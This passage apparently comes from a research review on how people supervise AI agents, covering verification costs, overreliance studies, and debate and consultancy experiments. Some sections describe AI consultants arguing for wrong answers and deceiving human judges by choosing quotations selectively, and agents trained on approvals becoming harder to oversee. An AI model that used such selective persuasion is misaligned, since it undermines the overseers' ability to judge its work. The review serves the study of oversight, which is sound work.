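People often confuse the two because a clear, sensible account feels like evidence that the work is good. The participants who accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed logical made this mistake. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) makes the same distinction for scientific papers, arguing that AI can easily produce plausible text but readers can't tell from how it reads whether it is reliable.

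Supervisors need to understand some of an agent's work before they can check it. For example, they can't check an estimated ticket price if they don't know that the agent estimated it. In the aquarium task, a clearer record might have helped the three people who missed the estimate, but the three who noticed it still needed the actual price.

Having the right evidence also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are probably higher than they would be for all runs, because a team that acts on such evidence may well succeed. But they suggest that a supervisor who recognised which line mattered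 could often find an error in the record.

A grounding theorist could object that the distinction is too sharp. When the agent ignored refunds, it had arguably misunderstood the request, and its code was evidence of that misunderstanding. For this reason, Brennan counts looking up the result of a command as grounding. On this view, the people who missed the defect had failed to ground their request with the agent.

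This is a fair description of some errors, but it changes the prediction. The new display in *Overseeing Agents* made the agent's account easier to understand, but it didn't necessarily make it easier to find out whether the agent had understood the user. If every check on an agent's work counts as grounding, "grounding helps people catch errors" also becomes true by definition. It is more useful to keep verification separate from grounding and ask what makes people verify.

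### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people check an AI's answers when checking takes little effort compared with its benefit. They proposed this to explain why, in earlier experiments, explanations didn't stop people from accepting wrong answers (overreliance). In those experiments, they argue, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task without help.

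A simple version of the reasoning is that a check is worth doing if

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent's work contains an error, a check would find it 80% of the time, and a missed error would take an hour to fix. The check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, so it's worth doing if it takes three minutes but not if it takes eight. If a run of good work lowers the supervisor's estimate to 2%, the expected saving falls to about one minute, and even the three-minute check no longer seems worthwhile.

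Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Explanations reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard, but not when they were easy. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were easier to understand or the mazes were harder.

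The result for easier explanations is some of the best evidence for the third prediction, because people caught more errors when a message took less effort to understand. But mazes are a special case, because understanding the explanation is almost the same as verifying the answer. Anyone who can follow a suggested route can see if it goes through a wall. An agent's claim that it has found every tuna recipe on a website is also easy to understand, but it is much harder to check.

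The two accounts make different predictions when understanding and checking come apart:

| Change | If people mainly miss errors because they don't understand the work | If people mainly miss errors because checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer account of the work that is no easier to check | They catch more errors | They catch about as many as before |
| A quicker way to check work they already understand | They catch about as many as before | They catch more errors |
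| Higher stakes | They put more effort into understanding and catch more errors | They check more and catch more errors |

The identical detection rates in *Overseeing Agents* fit the checking explanation better, but not perfectly. The new display linked the agent's claims to screenshots, which should have made them easier to check as well as to understand. The explanation could still hold if the links only helped people compare the claims with pages the agent had visited. Participants complained that they couldn't tell whether the agent had missed a better source. People may also have used the easier checking to finish sooner, much as ParallelPilot's users finished more tickets without feeling better able to redirect their agents.

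Later evidence on making checking easy is also mixed. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Although 87% used at least one at some point, some people still accepted answers without verifying them, and others used the chatbot itself to check them. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if its manner was warm, although warmth doesn't change how much effort checking takes.

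*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) also considers how people influence one another. In its simulations, making verification easier didn't reduce the harm from overreliance on its own, but letting people see that others were verifying led almost everyone to verify. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but a company could try making verification visible in real teams.

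The evidence supports the prediction about stakes less well. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. They first worked alone, then saw the same 40 pictures again with advice from an AI, which was wrong about 12 of the pictures. One group heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus, while the other heard that it was life-threatening and that the bonus was £4.50.

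People in the higher-stakes group took longer over their decisions when they had the AI's advice, as both accounts would predict. But they were no more accurate overall, and they accepted more of the wrong advice. When the AI disagreed with a correct first answer, a typical person in the lower-stakes group kept that answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% in the higher-stakes group, although this difference was not quite statistically significant.

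This contradicts the maze study, where higher rewards reduced overreliance. The most likely reason is that people can be certain of their answer to a maze but not of their judgement of an ambiguous picture. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. If so, higher stakes make people try harder, but the extra effort helps only when they know a way to check the answer.

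The findings on silent defects fit a modified version of this account of checking. Most people in that study were willing to spend time on extra checks, but they often chose one that could not have found the error. In terms of the formula, they overestimated the chance that the check would work. A quick check that is unlikely to find anything can be worse than no check if it makes people more confident.

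People's estimate of the chance of an error may also have changed. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. This looks like caution wearing off after one correct function, but the second group had only six people. Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%).

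### Did supervisors settle for too little?

Defenders of grounding theory could also reply that these supervisors may have set their grounding criterion too low, so the clearer display let them reach it sooner and they had no reason to keep checking. This would explain why they found errors faster but didn't find more of them.

Some participants settled for less than the task required. In *Overseeing Agents*, one person saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the programming tasks "felt low stakes" and didn't seem to deserve as much effort. The improvement after people saw their results would also be expected if the results had led them to raise their standards.

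However, a low criterion doesn't explain the confidence ratings well. Dissanayake and colleagues asked people how confident they were that their code met all the requirements. Someone who knowingly stopped early should have given a low rating, but most of those who left a silent defect in place gave a high one. They seem to have misjudged the evidence and thought they had done enough. Johnson's experiment also suggests misjudgement. Raising the stakes should raise the criterion, and people did take longer, but they accepted more wrong advice.

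The reply could also become circular unless researchers measure the criterion separately. They could ask supervisors to explain what an agent did before asking whether it was right. One group would get a quick summary, and the other would keep reading until they could answer detailed questions about the agent's steps. If the better-informed group caught more errors, the original supervisors had settled for too little understanding. If both groups missed the same errors, more understanding wouldn't have helped, and the supervisors needed a better test or more knowledge of the subject.

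### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

These experiments lasted about an hour, whereas people who work with agents supervise them for months. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires. Agents repeatedly ask for permission, so people get used to approving and stop paying attention to what they approve. Because agents do more of the underlying work, people also get less practice at it and become less able to recognise mistakes.

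Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could get worse over time. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour confident summaries and simplified plans, making agents harder to oversee even as their work became easier to approve. A display that raises users' confidence without helping them detect errors could contribute to this, because they would approve more wrong answers.

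Some evidence from practice supports the argument about attention. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers who rely on tests in this way can miss silent defects.

The claim that people lose their skills is harder to assess. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about older kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and present the training loop as a possibility. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding silent defects than people who rarely did. This is weak evidence against the claim because the study had 36 participants and didn't follow them over time.

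Mitchell and colleagues consider better explanations and records necessary but, unlike some critics, doubt that they are enough to solve the problem, because a tired or unskilled supervisor may not use them well and an explanation can itself encourage misplaced trust. They propose, among other things, that supervisors record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, take breaks, regularly do some of the work without AI, and have no targets that reward quick approval.

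Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in agents' work to see whether supervisors catch them. This would give employers information that confidence ratings can't, since people in both oversight experiments felt sure of work that was wrong. They acknowledge the risk that employers could use the same data to monitor employees, who might then concentrate on finding the planted errors.

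## Does letting the supervisor question the agents improve judgement?

A supervisor who can't tell from the record whether an agent's work is right can ask the agent about it. The fourth prediction was that asking takes effort but improves judgement, because a person who can ask is no longer only an overhearer. In the most direct comparison so far, people judged as accurately when they could only read as when they could also ask questions. People like tools that let them question or redirect a team of agents, but nobody has yet shown that these tools help them judge more accurately.

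### Judging two models that disagree

Much of the evidence comes from research on debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems could argue for opposite answers while a person who knows less than either decides which is right. Ideally, each system exposes the other's errors, including ones the judge wouldn't think to ask about.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates about science-fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had the full text. Each argued for a different answer over three rounds and could support it with quotations, which software checked against the story. In other sessions, called consultancies, the judge heard from only one model, which argued for an assigned answer whether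 or not it was right.

Khan and colleagues tested two versions each of debate and consultancy. In one, the human judge read a finished transcript, and in the other, the judge could write to the models between rounds. Twenty-one judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% when people saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the models made no difference to accuracy in the debates and no significant difference in the consultancies. The researchers were surprised, because a judge can use questions to steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

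With roughly 240 judgements in each version, the experiment could have missed a benefit of about six percentage points. Khan and colleagues expected people with access to the story to get at least 89% of the questions right, so the debates may also have left little room for improvement. The consultancies left more room, but questions didn't clearly help there either.

### Why asking often fails

A year earlier, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a similar task with people as the experts, most of them from a university debating team. Judges could ask questions in every session, so the study doesn't test whether asking helps, but it shows how asking can fail. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants who had to argue for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

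Judges had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant in 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, compared with 74% in Khan and colleagues' study. A consultant could quote passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoid the ones that contradicted it. If a judge's questions turned up nothing, the judge couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding something or there was nothing to find.

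A debate solves part of this problem because the other expert has a reason to bring up the missing passage. Michael and colleagues' debates were also shorter than their consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 12 found debates easier to judge. This seems to conflict with the first prediction, which implies that two agents should be harder to follow than one. But the debaters wrote short messages about a single question and pointed out the weaknesses in each other's arguments. Agents that share a goal may give their supervisor much less of this help.

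Michael and colleagues also put a price on each extra round, so their scores show whether the conversation was worth its cost:

score = log₂(probability the judge gave the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

A judge who immediately answers "50–50" scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people but −1.24 after consultancies with people, so the consultancy judges would have scored better by answering "50–50" at the start. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of that loss. Most of the loss came from confident mistakes, which this formula penalizes heavily. For example, a judge who is right 74% of the time but always 90% sure would average about −0.98 before any penalty for extra rounds, barely better than answering "50–50" immediately.

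Judges also didn't always use their chance to ask questions. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before the experts could answer each other.

### Later experiments

Two later studies measured people's opinions before and after they heard from the models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and claims about science and technology, such as whether anyone has achieved controlled nuclear fusion.

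| Study and format | Could people ask or reply? | Judgements | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman, debate | Yes | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman, one consultant | Yes | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro, debate | No | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro, one consultant | Yes | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro, discussion after reading a debate | Yes | 105 | 54.3% | 57.1% (not significant) |

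People's judgement improved after debates, whether or not they could ask questions, but didn't improve after they questioned a single consultant. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultancies raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy fell slightly.

The difference between Carro and colleagues' first two groups doesn't show that asking made people worse, because the groups also differed in how many models they heard from. The debate group also started ten percentage points lower, and with so few people, the two groups' final scores are too close to tell apart. The last row of the table is more relevant, because those people had read a debate before they joined a discussion with two other models, one arguing for each answer. The discussion gave them new arguments and a chance to respond, but any improvement was too small to detect.

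Rahman and colleagues' results show that a conversation can help people recognise the truth without making them more accurate overall. Judges who were wrong switched answers in 75% of the 83 sessions where the consultant had the right answer, while judges who were right switched in 51% of the 140 sessions where the consultant had the wrong one. Consultants were therefore more persuasive when they were right, but the judges had been right more often than wrong to begin with, so the misleading consultants had more correct answers to overturn. In these sessions, judges abandoned about 71 correct answers and corrected about 62 wrong ones.

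### Stopping and editing a running team

Software for supervising agents lets people do more than ask questions. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for developers of agent teams. It puts the agents' messages in a queue, so the user can pause the team, let messages through one at a time, or write to one agent or all of them. It also saves each agent's state before every message, so the user can go back to an earlier message, rewrite it, run the team again from there, and compare the two runs.

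For example, a team of five agents had to find how many times the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. The lead agent told the web-browsing agent to find the player and report the number, but the web-browsing agent reported the wrong one. One user rewrote the message to tell the agent to sort the table by walks and read the top row. In grounding terms, the user repaired a message between two other speakers. Of the 24 edits people made in the study, 14 made an instruction more specific in this way.

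Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger with 14 people at Microsoft. Six of them had to explain why two agent teams had failed, using the full tool for one and a read-only version for the other. They knew the correct answers and had 15 minutes per team. Their explanations were equally good with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages. They read for about ten minutes before trying an edit, which left little time for editing to help.

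Eight other people received a list of the errors that the first group had found and had 30 minutes to get a team of agents to the right answer. Two of them succeeded. Everyone edited at least one message, and the group rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5. No comparison group worked without the tool, so we can't tell whether two successes out of eight is a good result. The evidence shows that people found AGDebugger useful, but not that it improved their judgement.

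Editing has an advantage over asking an agent to explain itself, because the user can see what the team does differently and doesn't have to trust the agent's account. But the same team can behave differently each time it runs, and participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. If a team would have found the right answer one time in five anyway, a single success after an edit is weak evidence. To tell whether the edit helped, the user would have to run both versions several times.

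Magentic-UI, the Microsoft agent from the experiments on clearer displays, involves the user earlier. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a lead agent that can ask about an unclear request and then shows a plan, which the user can edit and must accept. The user can pause the team or take over its browser while it works, and can ask follow-up questions about the answer afterwards. Some actions, such as uploading a file, always need approval. For actions that may be hard to undo, such as clicking a button, a separate model decides whether to ask the user.

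The lead agent can also assign the user a step of the plan or ask for help, which makes the user an addressee. It is instructed to try the other agents first to minimize interruptions. This saves effort, but a team that hasn't noticed its mistake has no reason to ask. Mozannar and colleagues point out that developers lack a clear measure of when an agent should interrupt.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the interactive features on questions from GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, with other models playing the user. These simulated users were either more capable than the team or had extra information about the task. A team may do better with such a user simply because it received expert help, and the test doesn't measure whether a person who questions the team becomes better at judging its work. The researchers also studied real users, but only qualitatively, so whether questioning the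 team makes people's judgements more accurate remains an open question.

### Is it the question or the answer that helps?

Even if supervisors who asked questions did judge better, the reason might have little to do with grounding. Suppose a supervisor asks a coding agent why a page loads slowly, and the agent replies that the page queries the database 400 times, which wasn't in its report. Someone who read the same fact without asking for it might judge the work just as well, whereas grounding theory predicts an extra benefit for the person who asked.

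An experiment could separate the two effects by pairing each questioner with someone who reads the same questions and answers, much as Schober and Clark compared matchers with overhearers. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| Group | What they see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | The agents' report | 60% |
| Paired reader | The report and another person's questions and answers | 70% |
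| Questioner | The report and answers to their own questions | 75% |

In this example, the extra information adds ten percentage points and asking the questions oneself adds five. To have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference, researchers would need about 1,250 independent judgements in each of the last two groups, far more than any of these studies collected.

Khan and colleagues' consultancies come closest to this design. In the version where people only read, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant in the judge's place. Both groups saw a consultant answer questions, but only one group chose the questions. The groups didn't differ significantly, which suggests that choosing the questions added little. But they saw different questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't hold the information constant.

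The experiment should also include agents that argue for wrong answers, since a persuasive agent can use a question as another chance to mislead. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. Model judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were.

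How often the agents are wrong also matters. People have good reason to be suspicious of a consultant that is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concerns the more familiar case where people know that an AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Someone who expects a good answer may ask easier questions, or none, so an experiment should include agents that are usually right.

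The kind of answer may matter more than who asks for it. In another test with models as judges, Khan and colleagues found accuracy was highest when the experts could only present quotations and lowest when they could only argue. An explanation mainly helps a judge understand a claim, while a checked quotation also helps verify it. The experiment could therefore let some questioners ask only for explanations and others only for evidence. A supervisor in the evidence group could ask a coding agent to show the output of the test that had failed before, but couldn't ask whether it was sure its change worked.
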